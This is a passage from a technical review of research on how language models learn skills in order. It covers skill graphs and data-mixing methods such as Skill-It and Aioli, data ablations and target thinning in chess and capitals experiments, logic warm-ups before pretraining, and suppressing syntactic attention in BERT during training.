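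Other results do not follow the chain. Adding skill 2 to the training data helped with skill 4, but adding skill 3, which comes just before skill 4, made hardly any difference. In another version of the task, the second and third letters both depend on the first. Training on either of these two letters helped with the other, although neither calculation uses the other's result.

In that version the fourth letter depends on the second, so skill 4 uses skill 2 by design. The model took 2,100 steps to learn skill 4 alone and 2,700 steps to learn it from a mixture with skill 2, so the graph gets no arrow from skill 2 to skill 4. But if half of the mixture was skill 4, the model needed only 1,350 steps' worth of skill 4 data, 36% less than when it trained on skill 4 alone. Skill 2 may well have helped the model learn skill 4 without meeting the criterion for an arrow.

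The addition experiment treats each digit of the answer as a separate skill. Each question is about one digit, such as the ones digit of 106 + 071, which is 7. The model reached a loss of 0.01 on the ones digit in 32% fewer steps when trained on an equal mixture of ones and tens questions than when trained on ones questions alone.

The ones digit can be computed without the tens digit, so the tens-digit skill is not a component of the ones-digit skill. Training on the tens digit could still help in at least two ways. Both skills require adding single digits. The tens digit also depends on whether the ones column carries, and information about carries may help with the ones digit, as it seems to have helped the transformers in *Shattered Compositionality*. Chen and colleagues did not test which explanation is right.

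They also used Natural Instructions, a large collection of language tasks in which only 0.2% of the data is Spanish question generation. They trained one model on equal parts of four tasks, question generation and question answering in both Spanish and English. It saw a quarter as many examples of Spanish question generation as a model trained for as long on that task alone, but its loss on the task was 4.1% lower. Because the experiment added three other tasks at once, it does not show which of them helped. In a test that added only one task, text matching, the loss on stance detection (judging whether a text supports or opposes something) fell by 11%.

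### Estimating a whole graph

To test every pair of k skills, an experimenter trains one model on each skill and one on each pair, for a total of k + k(k − 1)/2 models. The experimenter uses each two-skill model to test both directions. Five skills need 15 training runs, 23 need 276, and 59 need 1,770, so the number of runs grows roughly with the square of the number of skills.

An approximation that takes less compute needs only one short training run per skill. The experimenter trains the model on one skill alone and draws an arrow from it to every other skill whose loss falls, weighted by the size of the fall.

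But the method that trains on A alone tests whether this practice improves B, not whether A reduces the data that B needs. A short run on one kind of question may teach the model a format that slightly lowers the loss on many others, which would produce arrows that the pair test would reject. The method would also miss an arrow if learning a component skill did nothing for a composite skill until the model practised the composite.

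Even the full pair test can miss prerequisites that help only in combination. In the 16-bit parity experiment described earlier, networks learned the composite with the help of four component tasks. With only one component, a network would still have to find the other 12 bits among 60, a choice with about 1.4 trillion possibilities. Testing one component at a time would probably produce no arrows in the graph.

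Chen and colleagues tested pairs only for LEGO and addition. All their graphs of ordinary text come from the cheap method, including these three:

| Dataset | What counts as a skill | Share of possible arrows present |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (instructions written by a language model) | Instruction type, such as "list" or "edit" | 97.4% |
| Pile of Law (legal and administrative texts) | Data source | 3.9% |
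| Natural Instructions | Task category | 42.7% |

The Alpaca graph may be complete. It has 38 skills, and the diagram leaves blank the 38 cells that pair a skill with itself. If the percentage counts those cells, a graph with every possible arrow would come to 37/38, or 97.4%. Either way, Chen and colleagues conclude that dividing the data like this helps little in choosing examples. Sampling the instruction types equally lowered the average loss by only 0.007 compared with random sampling.

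They read the nearly empty Pile of Law graph as a sign that its sources are independent. But 150 steps of training on one source may instead have adapted the pretrained model to that source's style and made it worse at the others. The graph would then have no arrow even between sources that draw on the same legal knowledge.

The graph also depends on how the data is divided into skills, and finding a good division automatically is hard. On LEGO, where the right division is known, grouping examples by a model's internal representations of them matched it at most 39% of the time. Grouping them by their losses across ten training runs reached 61%.

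### From a graph to a training mixture

Skill-It uses the graph to adjust the training data in rounds. Let pᵢ be the share of skill i in the current mixture, Lⱼ the current loss on skill j, and Aᵢⱼ the weight of the arrow from i to j. The method assumes that one round of training changes the loss to

new Lⱼ = Lⱼ × (1 − Σᵢ Aᵢⱼpᵢ).

From this rule Chen and colleagues derive an update for the mixture:

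new pᵢ ∝ pᵢ × exp(η Σⱼ AᵢⱼLⱼ),

where η controls how fast the shares change. A skill gains weight if the loss is still high on it or on skills that it helps. In most of the experiments with several rounds, the sum covers the losses from the last three rounds.

In an invented example of one update, each skill has a weight of 0.4 on itself, and both components have an arrow of weight 0.2 to "RUNNING". The current shares are equal, and η is 2.

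| | Putting a word into capitals | "run" to "running" | "run" to "RUNNING" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current loss | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Σⱼ AᵢⱼLⱼ | 0.08 + 0.40 = 0.48 | 0.24 + 0.40 = 0.64 | 0.80 |
| exp(2 × sum) | 2.61 | 3.60 | 4.95 |
| New share | 23% | 32% | 44% |
| New share if the graph had no arrows | 15% | 21% | 64% |

Because of the arrows between skills in the graph, the method keeps more of the training on the component skills instead of moving most of it to the skill with the highest loss.

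However, the loss rule describes prerequisites poorly. Under the rule, the final loss is the starting loss multiplied by one factor for each round. Because the order of multiplication makes no difference, training on the components first and the composite second would give the same final losses as the reverse.

The rule also adds up what each skill contributes. In the example, a round of "RUNNING" alone would cut its loss by 40%, while a round of the equal mixture would cut it by 27%. Chen and colleagues' graph for LEGO has the same form, with a weight of 1 from each skill to itself and 0.5 for each arrow. The rule therefore implies that practising skill 3 alone is the fastest way to learn it, which is the opposite of what they measured. The update may still choose useful data, but that would not be evidence that models learn in the way the rule describes.

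### How much equal sampling already achieves

A much simpler way to use the graph is to find the skills that help with a target skill and split the training data equally among them and the target. The table shows how much this method and Skill-It each improve on training on the target alone.

| Target skill | Measure | Equal shares | Skill-It |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEGO skill 3 | Reduction in steps to a loss of 0.01 | 35.9% | 38.1% |
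| Ones digit in addition | Reduction in steps to a loss of 0.01 | 32% | 59% |
| Spanish question generation | Reduction in loss | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| Stance detection | Reduction in loss | 11% | 13.6% |

Except in addition, most of the benefit comes from including the right skills, and adjusting their shares during training adds little. When the aim is to learn all the skills, equal sampling does not need a graph at all, only a list of skills. It still achieves most of the improvement over random sampling:

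| Task | Random | Equal shares | Skill-It |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEGO, average accuracy | 62.9% | 98.5% | 99.4% |
| Natural Instructions, average loss, 125 million weights | 2.173 | 2.115 | 2.103 |
| Natural Instructions, average loss, 1.3 billion weights | 1.985 | 1.907 | 1.883 |

Equal sampling accounts for 98%, 83% and 76% of the improvement in the three rows. In the second row, Skill-It had a lower loss than equal sampling on 13 of the 23 task categories and a higher one on the other 10.

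These LEGO figures come from the first version of the paper, and the NeurIPS version revised some of them. In the NeurIPS version, Skill-It finished at 99.3%. Its advantage is clearer in speed, since halfway through training it was at least 8.3 points ahead of every other method.

The LEGO results also provide some good evidence against a pure frequency account. Random sampling used an unbalanced dataset in which skill 5 made up 45% of the data, but the model's accuracy on that skill was only 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Equal sampling cut skill 5's share to 20%, and accuracy rose to 98%. The model learned the skill far better with less than half as much training on it, presumably because it got more training on skills 1 to 3.

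Yet those skills are not all necessary. The published version reports two baselines that rank individual examples by difficulty, one starting with the easiest and the other with the hardest. Both reached a lower loss on skill 5 than Skill-It did, but neither exceeded 68% accuracy on skill 3. A model can therefore do well on the fifth letter in the chain while often failing on the third.

Chen and colleagues also tried teaching the skills in sequence, ranked by the pretrained model's loss on each. In the first version of the paper, average LEGO accuracy was 67% when they started with the lowest-loss skills and 83% when they started with the highest-loss ones. Mixing all the skills equally from the start gave 98.5%. Initial loss may be a poor guide to a skill's place in the chain, so these results do not rule out a better sequence.

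The largest experiment continued training a model with 3 billion weights on RedPajama, a collection of seven data sources. Chen and colleagues report that the Skill-It mixture gave higher average accuracy on eight tests after 1 billion tokens (64.4%) than equal shares of the sources gave after 3 billion (64.3%). But equal shares had already reached 64.2% after 1 billion tokens, so the difference is too small to tell us much about the method or the graph.

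### Aioli and later work on data mixtures

In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) proposed a new method, also called Aioli, and compared Skill-It and several similar methods with equal sampling. (Mayee Chen is also the first author of the Skill-It paper.) They trained models with 160 million weights on six combinations of data sources and measured perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better). The last two columns of the table show the change from equal sampling.

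| Data sources | Perplexity with equal sampling | Skill-It | Aioli |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv, Stack Exchange | 16.53 | −0.33 | −0.21 |
| GitHub, C4 (web text) | 35.99 | +0.55 | −0.34 |
| Books, Stack Exchange | 47.19 | −0.73 | −0.44 |
| ArXiv, books, Stack Exchange | 35.11 | −0.57 | −0.23 |
| Common Crawl, GitHub, Wikipedia | 41.58 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| All seven sources | 26.43 | −0.18 | −0.24 |

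Skill-It beat equal sampling on five of the six combinations, more than any other existing method in the comparison, but the improvements were 2% or less. It also needed one extra training run for each data source. When the researchers limited all such extra training to half the length of the main run, Skill-It beat equal sampling on only three combinations.

The researchers found that within a round of training, the loss on each source does depend almost linearly on the shares in the mixture, but existing methods put inaccurate weights into the formula. Skill-It measures its graph once, before the main run, whereas Aioli keeps re-estimating how much each source helps the others as training goes on. Aioli's approach fits the idea that the value of practising A depends on what the model has already learned. But sources such as GitHub and Wikipedia each teach many skills, so the comparison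 tests Skill-It as a method for mixing data, not for finding prerequisites.

Later work on data mixtures has largely the same practical aim. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) describes methods that use small experiments to predict good proportions for each source, for example by fitting a formula that relates proportions to loss. Such a method can succeed without identifying which skill helps which. According to a survey, *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), researchers still regard equal sampling and sampling in proportion to the size of each source as strong baselines.

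### From a better mixture to a prerequisite

An arrow from the pair test is good evidence of facilitation. Both copies of the model train for the same number of steps, so extra training can't explain the result. An unrelated skill would take up half of the mixture and slow the learning of B. The test is stronger in this respect than correlations between checkpoints.

If adding examples of skill A helps a model learn skill B, that is weak evidence for the prerequisite explanation of learning order, which also requires that the model learns A before B and learns B late because of A. When the training data mixes A and B, the model practises both skills throughout. It might learn B first, with A's examples helping only through a hidden shared component, such as the question format common to English and Spanish question generation.

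GPT-Neo was already pretrained, so it had some grasp of English and probably of simple logic before the first LEGO example. The arrows therefore describe how a pretrained model learns further skills, which may differ from how an untrained model learns its first ones.

An experimenter could address several of these problems by training in two stages. One copy of an untrained model would first learn A, while another trained for the same amount on an unrelated task of similar difficulty. Both would then train on B alone. If the first copy needed fewer examples of B, learning A first would have helped. A third copy could first practise only what A and B are thought to share, to check whether that shared component explains the benefit. This experiment would not show whether A delays B in ordinary pretraining. Testing that requires changing the pretraining data.

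### Graphs inferred from text

Other researchers use the term "skill graph" for diagrams they build without training experiments. *MASS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to list the skills in each of 100,000 mathematics problems. It then merged near-duplicates, which left 46,490 skills, and connected any two that occurred in the same problem. For example, factoring polynomials and solving quadratic equations are connected because one problem can require both.

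These lines have no direction, so they cannot represent prerequisites. They show which skills are used together in problems, not which ones make others easier to learn. Li and colleagues use the graph to select mathematical text that covers many common skills and combinations of skills. For the same number of training tokens, models trained on the selected text did 3.3% to 5.9% better than models trained on the full datasets. This supports the selection method, but a model could benefit from such text even if learning one skill in it did not make any other easier to learn.

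*SkillDAG* (2026) uses "skill" for a package that an AI agent can load to do a task. One of its five types of link means that one package requires another to run. This dependence has nothing to do with the order in which a model learns.

In *CurLL*, a BabyLM workshop study, Kalyan, Mishra and colleagues (2025) do intend their arrows to represent prerequisites. They took more than 1,300 specific skills from curricula for children up to the age of 10 and had a language model predict which skills depend on which, and how strongly, on a scale from 1 to 5. One arrow of strength 5 makes counting up to 20 objects a prerequisite for adding and subtracting three-digit numbers. The model inferred these arrows from descriptions of the skills, so they are judgements about a school curriculum and not measurements from training.

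Kalyan and colleagues checked whether the graph's arrows mostly run from earlier school years to later ones, and found that they do. They acknowledge some errors, such as an arrow from an English skill to a science skill taught a year earlier. The check is weak, because a graph based only on the order of the curriculum would also pass it.

They also trained models with 135 million weights on text written for five successive school stages. The highest possible score on each stage is 15.

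| Training data | Score on the first stage | Score on the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Last stage only | 10.43 | 9.82 |
| All stages, shuffled together | 12.73 | 9.79 |
| All stages, in school order | 11.56 | 10.44 |

Training in school order gave the best result on the last stage, as we would expect if earlier skills help with later ones. But the model had also just trained on that stage and had partly forgotten the first one, so recent practice could also explain the result. Training in reverse order would help separate the two explanations. If only recent practice matters, a model trained in reverse should have about the same advantage on the first stage as the model trained in school order had on the last.

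The graph could still save work by narrowing down which pairs to test. Testing all pairs of the 1,343 skills would take about 900,000 training runs. Kalyan and colleagues suggest using the predicted arrows to test whether learning one skill improves another. An experimenter could start with the strongest arrows and some pairs that the language model labeled as unrelated.

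## Withholding, returning and adding training data

When runs that learn capitals early also learn "RUNNING" early, the cause may be something that gives practice at both skills, such as an early batch of headlines. To rule that out, an experimenter can train two copies of the model on the same text in the same order, but give only one of them extra practice at capitals outside words like "RUNNING". If the copy without that practice learns "RUNNING" much later, the practice probably helped.

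A data ablation means retraining a model without chosen examples, or without their training signal. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) points out that most grammar studies using this method have looked only at examples that help a model generalise, not at examples that stop it from generalising. Both effects are possible between skills too, because practice at skill A may delay skill B if the two compete for weights.

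### What has to stay the same

To keep the total amount of training equal, the experimenter can replace A's examples with other text, but that text may teach something useful for B. A third copy that loses an equal amount of unrelated text shows how much of the delay comes from losing text of any kind.

Comparing the copies at the same background loss separates a delay in B from slow learning in general. But if A helps with most kinds of text, and progress on that text helps with B, this comparison leaves out part of A's effect on B.

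The filter usually misses some examples of A. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) describes a deliberately broad filter for words such as "herself". It removed every sentence in which a word ending in "self" or "selves" came after at least two nouns or pronouns, about 0.067% of the corpus. The researchers then read a random sample of the remaining text to look for missed examples.

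The hardest examples of a prerequisite skill A to remove are those inside examples of B, the skill that depends on it. Every "RUNNING" is also an example of capitals, so removing all examples of A would remove B as well. An ablation can therefore measure only the contribution of examples of A that occur outside B.

### A missing construction

English speakers accept "a beautiful five days", although "a five days" is wrong. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024) tested whether models can learn this pattern from training data that doesn't contain it. Misra and Mahowald trained 97-million-parameter transformers on BabyLM, a corpus of about 100 million words, roughly the scale of a child's experience. The pattern occurs 2,448 times in the corpus, in about 0.02% of utterances.

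For each test phrase, the model had to score the correct version above four faulty ones, which had the wrong word order or lacked the article, adjective or number. Models trained on the whole corpus did this about 70% of the time, compared with 47% for models trained without the pattern. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, which assumes that the four comparisons are independent and that each has a 50% chance of success. The 47% is also well above 20%, the rate at which a model that scored all five versions at random would put the correct one first.

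Another version of the corpus replaced the pattern with an ungrammatical order, such as "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this version scored only 37% on the ungrammatical order, while models trained without any examples of the real pattern scored higher on the real one. Something else in English must therefore help models learn the real pattern.

A few missed examples probably do not explain the 47%. The search for the pattern found 17 of 18 cases in a hand-checked sample. The researchers also planted 300 phrases with an ungrammatical order in the corpus, and this hardly changed the models' scores on either order.

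To find what helped models learn the pattern, Misra and Mahowald removed both the pattern and others that might be related to it from the training data. They repeated other sentences so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

| Also removed | Example | Number removed | Effect on the missing pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pattern after "the" and similar words | "the usual forty dollars" | 15,781 | Almost none |
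| "A few", "a couple" and so on with a plural | "a few plums" | 55,373 | Large |
| These, plus amounts that take a singular verb | "6 months is a long time" | 62,744 | Large |
| Adjectives after "a" or "an", until they are no more common there than numbers | "a long" | 571,874 | Large |
| Random text (control) | | 571,874 | Small |

Removing phrases that treat an amount as a single thing made the missing pattern 36.5% less likely on average. A control that removed about nine times as much text at random did far less harm, so the loss of text can't explain the result. Removing phrases with "the", which look most like the pattern, made almost no difference, so surface similarity is a poor guide to which examples help.

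Removing the related patterns had a smaller effect when the rare pattern itself stayed in the corpus. The related patterns therefore matter most when the model has no direct examples, which is what we would expect of facilitating skills. But the study measured performance at the end of training, not when the models learned each pattern, so it does not show that they learned "a few days" before "a beautiful five days", or that the rare pattern came late because they had to learn the common one first.

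*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) extends the method to 15 grammatical phenomena. It finds related sentences with influence functions, which estimate how much each training sentence affects a prediction, rather than relying on a linguist's guesses. It then removes the 60,000 most influential sentences that are not direct examples and retrains models without them. *Under the Influence* (2026) extends the method to removals of up to 5.6 billion tokens. It also describes an earlier negative result, in which models learned from direct examples but failed to generalise from indirect ones.

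A model may also learn a construction's form without its meaning. BabyLM models in *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) were sensitive to the grammar of phrases with "let alone", but scored only 4.9% on a test of what such phrases imply. Misra and Mahowald likewise removed forms from the training data and tested models on form, so their result doesn't show whether the models understood the meaning.

### Thinning the signal and leaving the text

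Removing a sentence from the training data to withhold one thing it teaches also removes everything else it teaches. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, avoid this with a method they call target thinning. During pretraining, a model predicts each token and then uses it as input for later predictions. Target thinning drops chosen tokens from the loss but leaves them in the text, so the model still receives them as input but isn't trained to predict them.

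The main experiments use chess games, with one token per move. A player whose king is under attack, or in check, must move the king, capture the attacker or block the attack. This happens on about 7% of boards. A model's score is the probability it gives to legal replies, as a share of the total it gives to legal replies and to moves that leave the king exposed.

A model with 9.7 million weights that kept only 10% of its in-check targets reached a score of 0.70 later than a model that kept them all. Its background loss had to fall 0.40 nats further first (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Removing random targets at the same density caused no delay. Filtering out whole games that contain a check caused 78–87% as much delay as removing individual in-check targets at the same remaining share, so the two methods roughly agree.

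### Support from the rest of the corpus

A model with no in-check targets still learns something about replying to check. To measure how much, Marosi and Antal compare three models at the same background loss. One keeps all the targets, one keeps none, and one keeps a fraction f. If O is the odds that the model prefers a legal reply, their theory predicts

O(f) = f × O(1) + (1 − f) × O(0).

They define corpus support, written τ (tau), by

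τ / (1 + τ) = O(0) / O(1).

Support is thus the odds that a model reaches without the skill's targets, divided by the further odds that those targets bring. Putting the two formulas together gives

O(f) / O(1) = (f + τ) / (1 + τ).

Suppose the odds are 20 to 1 with all the targets and 2 to 1 with none. Then τ is 0.11, and a model that keeps 10% of the targets should have odds of 3.8 to 1. That is 19% of the full odds rather than 10%, because the rest of the corpus partly makes up for the missing targets.

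With τ taken from the two extreme models, the formula predicted the scores of 15 partly thinned models with a typical error of 0.039 in log odds, or about 4% in the odds. It was less accurate for six skills in other domains, such as the board game Othello and web text, where typical errors ranged from 0.26 to 1.7. The derivation allows each position its own τ, but even in chess the formula worked better with one average τ for all positions. The formula summarizes the chess data well, but the theory behind it is less secure.

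Corpus support fell from about 0.15 at a background loss of 2.8 nats to about 0.015 at 1.85 nats. Over that stretch, the odds of the model without in-check targets still grew 1.5-fold, compared with fivefold for the fully trained model, so the fall does not mean that the rest of the corpus stopped helping.

Thinning leaves some replies to check in the text, so Marosi and Antal also trained models on games without any checks. At the first check of a new game, these models ranked the player's actual move first among the legal replies 65–68% of the time, compared with 68–71% for fully trained models and 41% for a ranking by how common each move is. But the models trained without checks put only about half of their total probability on legal moves, compared with 85–91% for the fully trained ones, so they had learned which replies are good without learning that a check requires a reply.

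### Which part of the corpus helps?

To call a skill a prerequisite, a researcher has to show that this particular skill provides the support. In the closest test among the chess experiments, Marosi and Antal removed the training signal from positions where the king was not in check but an otherwise normal move would expose it. Corpus support fell by 63%. Removing 28.7% of positions at random cut it by 33%, and removing 15.7% cut it by 19%. Support therefore comes partly from chess positions in general, but practice at keeping the king safe contributes more than its share.

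The 63% comes from fitting the formula to models that kept none, 3%, 30% or all of their in-check targets. The fit counts only effects that vary with this fraction, and sets aside any harm that is the same for every model. When τ is 0.027, as at a background loss of about 1.95 nats, a 63% cut leaves 0.010. The formula then implies the following odds at a single position:

| In-check targets kept | Odds after removing the related signal, as a share of the odds before |
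|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 3% | 70% |
| 30% | 95% |
| All | 98% |

As with the English construction, related practice matters most when direct practice is missing. This result is good evidence that practice on a named group of positions helps with another skill, although it comes from models of one size and two random seeds. It is not evidence of a strict prerequisite, and it does not show whether the models learned to avoid exposing the king before they learned to answer a check.

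### A permuted rule and a failure to transfer

If a model quickly learns a withheld skill once its targets return, the model may simply have become better at learning anything. Starting from their latest checkpoints, chess models trained without in-check targets needed 0.10–0.78% as many tokens as a new model to learn those targets once they were restored, or 3.1–7.5% counting the 50 steps that restart the optimiser.

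The control is a permuted rule, which swaps the moves in the in-check targets according to one fixed scheme. For instance, wherever the player moved the king to e2, the target might always be a knight move to f6. New models needed almost the same number of tokens to learn each rule. Models already trained on the rest of the corpus needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the permuted rule as the true one.

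In another set of runs, both kinds of help were large. Learning the true rule from a late checkpoint of a model with 9.7 million weights took about 0.8% of the tokens needed from scratch. Learning the permuted rule took about 10%, so general progress helped even with an arbitrary rule, but the permuted rule still needed almost 13 times as many tokens as the true one. Earlier in training it had needed only 1.6 times as many, so the true rule's advantage grew as the model learned more chess.

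Part of that advantage may come from interference. A model that has half learned the true rule must unlearn it to learn the permuted one, so the permuted rule may be harder to learn than a completely unfamiliar one. The ratio may therefore overstate how much the rest of the corpus helped with the true rule.

"Replying to check" also turned out to be more than one skill. A knight's check cannot be blocked, so examples of it include only king moves and captures as replies. Marosi and Antal made copies of the model trained on games without checks and trained each copy on 3,072 examples of one kind. The table shows how much probability each copy then put on legal moves.

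| Extra training | Knight checks | Checks that only a block can answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Replies to knight checks | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Blocks | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Ordinary moves | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Replies to first checks of any kind | 0.86 | 0.62 |

Practice at one kind of reply did not improve the other. Practice on ordinary moves produced the same small fall, from 0.39 to 0.35, so the fall was not specific to knight checks. Each kind of example had only one run, and only 92 test positions required a block, but the gaps are large. A researcher who treated "replying to check" as one node in a skill graph would have wrongly expected transfer.

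### Country capitals

Marosi and Antal repeated the experiment with web text and models with 7 billion weights. They removed the training signal wherever the text named a country's capital soon after the country, then restored it at six points in training. They counted a model as having learned the capitals when it gave the right answer an average probability of 0.20 among 102 possible answers. The token counts below are shares of the roughly 1.65 billion tokens that a model needed when it had the signal from the start.

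| Training step at which the signal returned | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 or earlier | Not reached within 35% | Not reached within 36% |
| 5,793 | 15% | 22% |
| 8,192 | 11% | 12% |
| 12,817 | 1.8% | 1.1% |

When the researchers gave each country the wrong capital, the model needed 12 times as many tokens to learn the false capitals as the true ones if it started from the last checkpoint, but only 1.3 times as many if it started from scratch. The rest of the web text had therefore made the true capitals easier to learn, though interference may again explain part of the gap.

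These results do not identify what prepared the models for the withheld skill. The models still read the names of the capitals and practised the reverse task, naming the country a city belongs to. That task is an obvious candidate for a facilitating skill, and an experimenter could test this by withholding it too. Falling background loss reflects progress on thousands of skills at once, so it is much easier to show that general progress helps than to show which skill does.

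### Adding data before pretraining

An experimenter can also add a skill instead of removing one. Skill-It's training mixtures teach A alongside B, but a warm-up before ordinary pretraining teaches A first. *Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) used formal logic as the warm-up. A network with 254 million weights had to write the next step of a proof, such as deriving Q from "P or Q" and "not P", given the premises, the steps so far and the intended conclusion.

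After about 2.6 billion tokens of this, the researchers discarded only the weights tied to the logical symbols, then trained the network on about 100 billion tokens of English web text. Other networks had warm-ups of similar length on bracket languages or on sorting and set operations, and one had no warm-up. They tested the networks on 17 tasks from Liu and colleagues' implicit curriculum study, including plurals, gerunds and working out what a pronoun refers to.

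| Warm-up | Final average accuracy | Final perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 87.4% | 11.07 |
| Bracket languages | 80.3% | 11.07 |
| None | 77.3% | 11.18 |
| Sorting and set operations | 76.8% | 11.09 |

The network that trained on logic first reached 80% average accuracy with 36 billion fewer tokens of English than the one without a warm-up, or about 33 billion fewer tokens in total if the logic is counted. The exact figure is doubtful, because the network without a warm-up finished below 80%. Either it passed 80% earlier and then fell below it, or the two comparisons use different averages.

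The other warm-ups control for the amount of training. Warming up on sorting or set operations did not raise final accuracy, so an extra 2.6 billion tokens of structured data are not enough to produce a gain. General progress in language modeling doesn't explain the gap either, since networks that began with logic and those that began with brackets reached the same final perplexity but differed by 7 points on the tasks.

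Still, Cheng and colleagues do not show that logic is a prerequisite for these skills. Forming a plural does not involve proving anything. The warm-up may instead have taught something more basic, such as copying symbols over long distances. The logic examples could be up to 2,048 tokens long, compared with only 128 for the others, and the learning rate was twice as high for logic, so the effect may not have come from the content of the proofs. Each result also comes from a single full training run.

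The learning order gives little evidence that logic supplied a missing prerequisite. Networks warmed up on logic and networks with no warm-up learned 14 tasks in similar orders. The rank correlation was 0.80, about the same as the average between different models in the implicit curriculum study. If logic had supplied a prerequisite for only some of the tasks, we would expect those tasks to move ahead of the others. Fourteen tasks are too few to rule out several such moves, but logic seems mainly to have made learning faster or better in general.

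### A two-by-two design

The earlier predictions for frequency, complexity and prerequisites each concern a single change to the data. Varying the data for two skills reveals more. Let A be writing a word in capitals and B be turning "run" into "RUNNING". The experimenter either keeps or reduces the training signal for each skill, which gives four training runs.

Suppose the model needs 40 billion tokens to learn A and another 60 billion to learn B from A. Suppose also that cutting a skill's signal to a tenth means the model needs ten times as many tokens to learn it. If A only facilitates B, the model can also learn B directly, in 300 billion tokens with B's full signal or 3,000 billion with a tenth of it. The table shows when each account predicts the model will acquire B, in billions of tokens. All the numbers are invented.

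| A's data | B's data | Pure frequency | Pure complexity | A facilitates B | A is a strict prerequisite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Thinned | Kept | 100 | 100 | 300 | 460 |
| Kept | Thinned | 1,000 | 100 | 640 | 640 |
| Thinned | Thinned | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Reducing the training data for skill A alone delays skill B only if B depends on A in some way. Pure frequency predicts no delay, and neither does an account that combines frequency with a fixed complexity for each skill, so a delay would rule out both.

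Thinning the data for both A and B helps to show whether the model can learn B without A. If A is strictly necessary, thinning it delays B by 360 billion tokens, however much data B has. If the model can learn B directly, thinning A delays B by only 200 billion tokens when B's examples are plentiful, but by 360 billion when they are rare and learning B directly is slow. In both the English construction and the chess positions, related data mattered most when direct examples were scarce, which fits this second pattern. However, if learning B directly took more than 460 billion tokens, the four numbers would be the same as if A were strictly necessary. To separate those cases, the experimenter would have to withhold A completely and keep training.

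The design also needs a matched but unrelated stand-in for A, such as naming a country's currency. Here are invented results with that control:

| Other signal thinned | B acquired, own data kept | B acquired, own data thinned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 640 |
| Currencies | 110 | 660 |
| Capitals | 300 | 1,000 |

Thinning the currency data delays B by 10 billion tokens, so 190 of the 200 billion tokens of delay in the middle column are specific to capitals. If it had instead delayed B until 290 billion tokens, nearly all of the delay would have come from losing general support, and there would be no particular reason to consider capitals a prerequisite.

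The experimenter should also check that thinning delayed A. If the model still learned capitals after 45 billion tokens, because it got enough practice from other text, B would hardly be delayed even if it depended completely on A. Repeating each run with several seeds would show whether a delay is larger than the variation between runs.

To measure how much the wait for A delays B, the experimenter still needs a run in which the model has A from the start. In this example, that model would acquire B after 60 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, so the wait for capitals accounts for 40% of the time B normally takes.

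## Intervening on the network while it trains

A network can build the mechanism for a skill without training on examples of that skill. The chess models that trained on games without checks still learned which moves are good responses to a check. A closer test of whether an earlier skill is strictly necessary for a later one is to block the earlier skill's mechanism during training and see whether the later skill still forms.

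Switching off part of a finished network can show whether the network uses that part, but not whether it needed the part to learn. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports such a test on induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. Without them, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance at predicting artificial sequences, while switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. The finished models therefore use induction heads for this task.

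### Suppressing attention to grammar

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Angelica Chen (not the Chen of Skill-It), Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) blocked a mechanism in BERT during training. BERT is a language model that fills in hidden words from the text on both sides. For each word, each of its attention heads assigns weights to the other words and draws most information from those with the highest weights. To predict "nests" in "builds ugly nests", one head may give the most weight to the adjective and another to the verb.

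The researchers measured how often the best attention head for each kind of grammatical link gave its highest weight to the right word. This share rose abruptly while loss was falling steeply, between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Scores on BLiMP, a test of grammatical judgement, began to rise steeply soon afterwards.

To test whether the ability depended on the attention, they added a penalty to the loss:

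total loss = prediction loss + λ × Σ γ(i, j).

The sum runs over all pairs of words that a parsing program identified as grammatically linked. γ(i, j) is the highest attention weight from word i to word j in any head, plus the highest from j to i. A positive λ penalizes attention between linked words, and a negative λ rewards it. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Attention to linked words | Loss, 100,000 steps | BLiMP | Loss, 300,000 steps | BLiMP |
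|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical ability, but the overall BLiMP scores suggest only that it helps with grammatical ability. Guessing gives 50% on BLiMP, and at 300,000 steps the networks with suppressed syntactic attention still beat guessing by about half as much as the ordinary networks did. The researchers also say that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of these abilities.

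The penalty also raised the prediction loss, so it may have made training worse in general. Two comparisons in the table count against this. After 300,000 steps, the suppressed networks had about the same loss as the ordinary ones at 100,000, yet scored 12 points lower on grammar. The networks with promoted attention had the worst loss of all, but their grammar was intact. This is fairly good evidence that the damage was specific to grammar, though there were only three runs of each kind and the standard errors were as high as five points.

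It's less clear that grammatical links were what mattered. Linked words usually stand close together, and the suppressed networks attended less to nearby words in general. Penalising attention between equally close but unlinked words would help to separate the effect of grammar from that of distance. Chen and colleagues accept that the cause may be something closely associated with syntactic attention.

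Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, applied the same penalty to two-layer GPT-2 models, which predict text from left to right, and BLiMP scores fell, as they had with BERT.

### Why brief suppression helped

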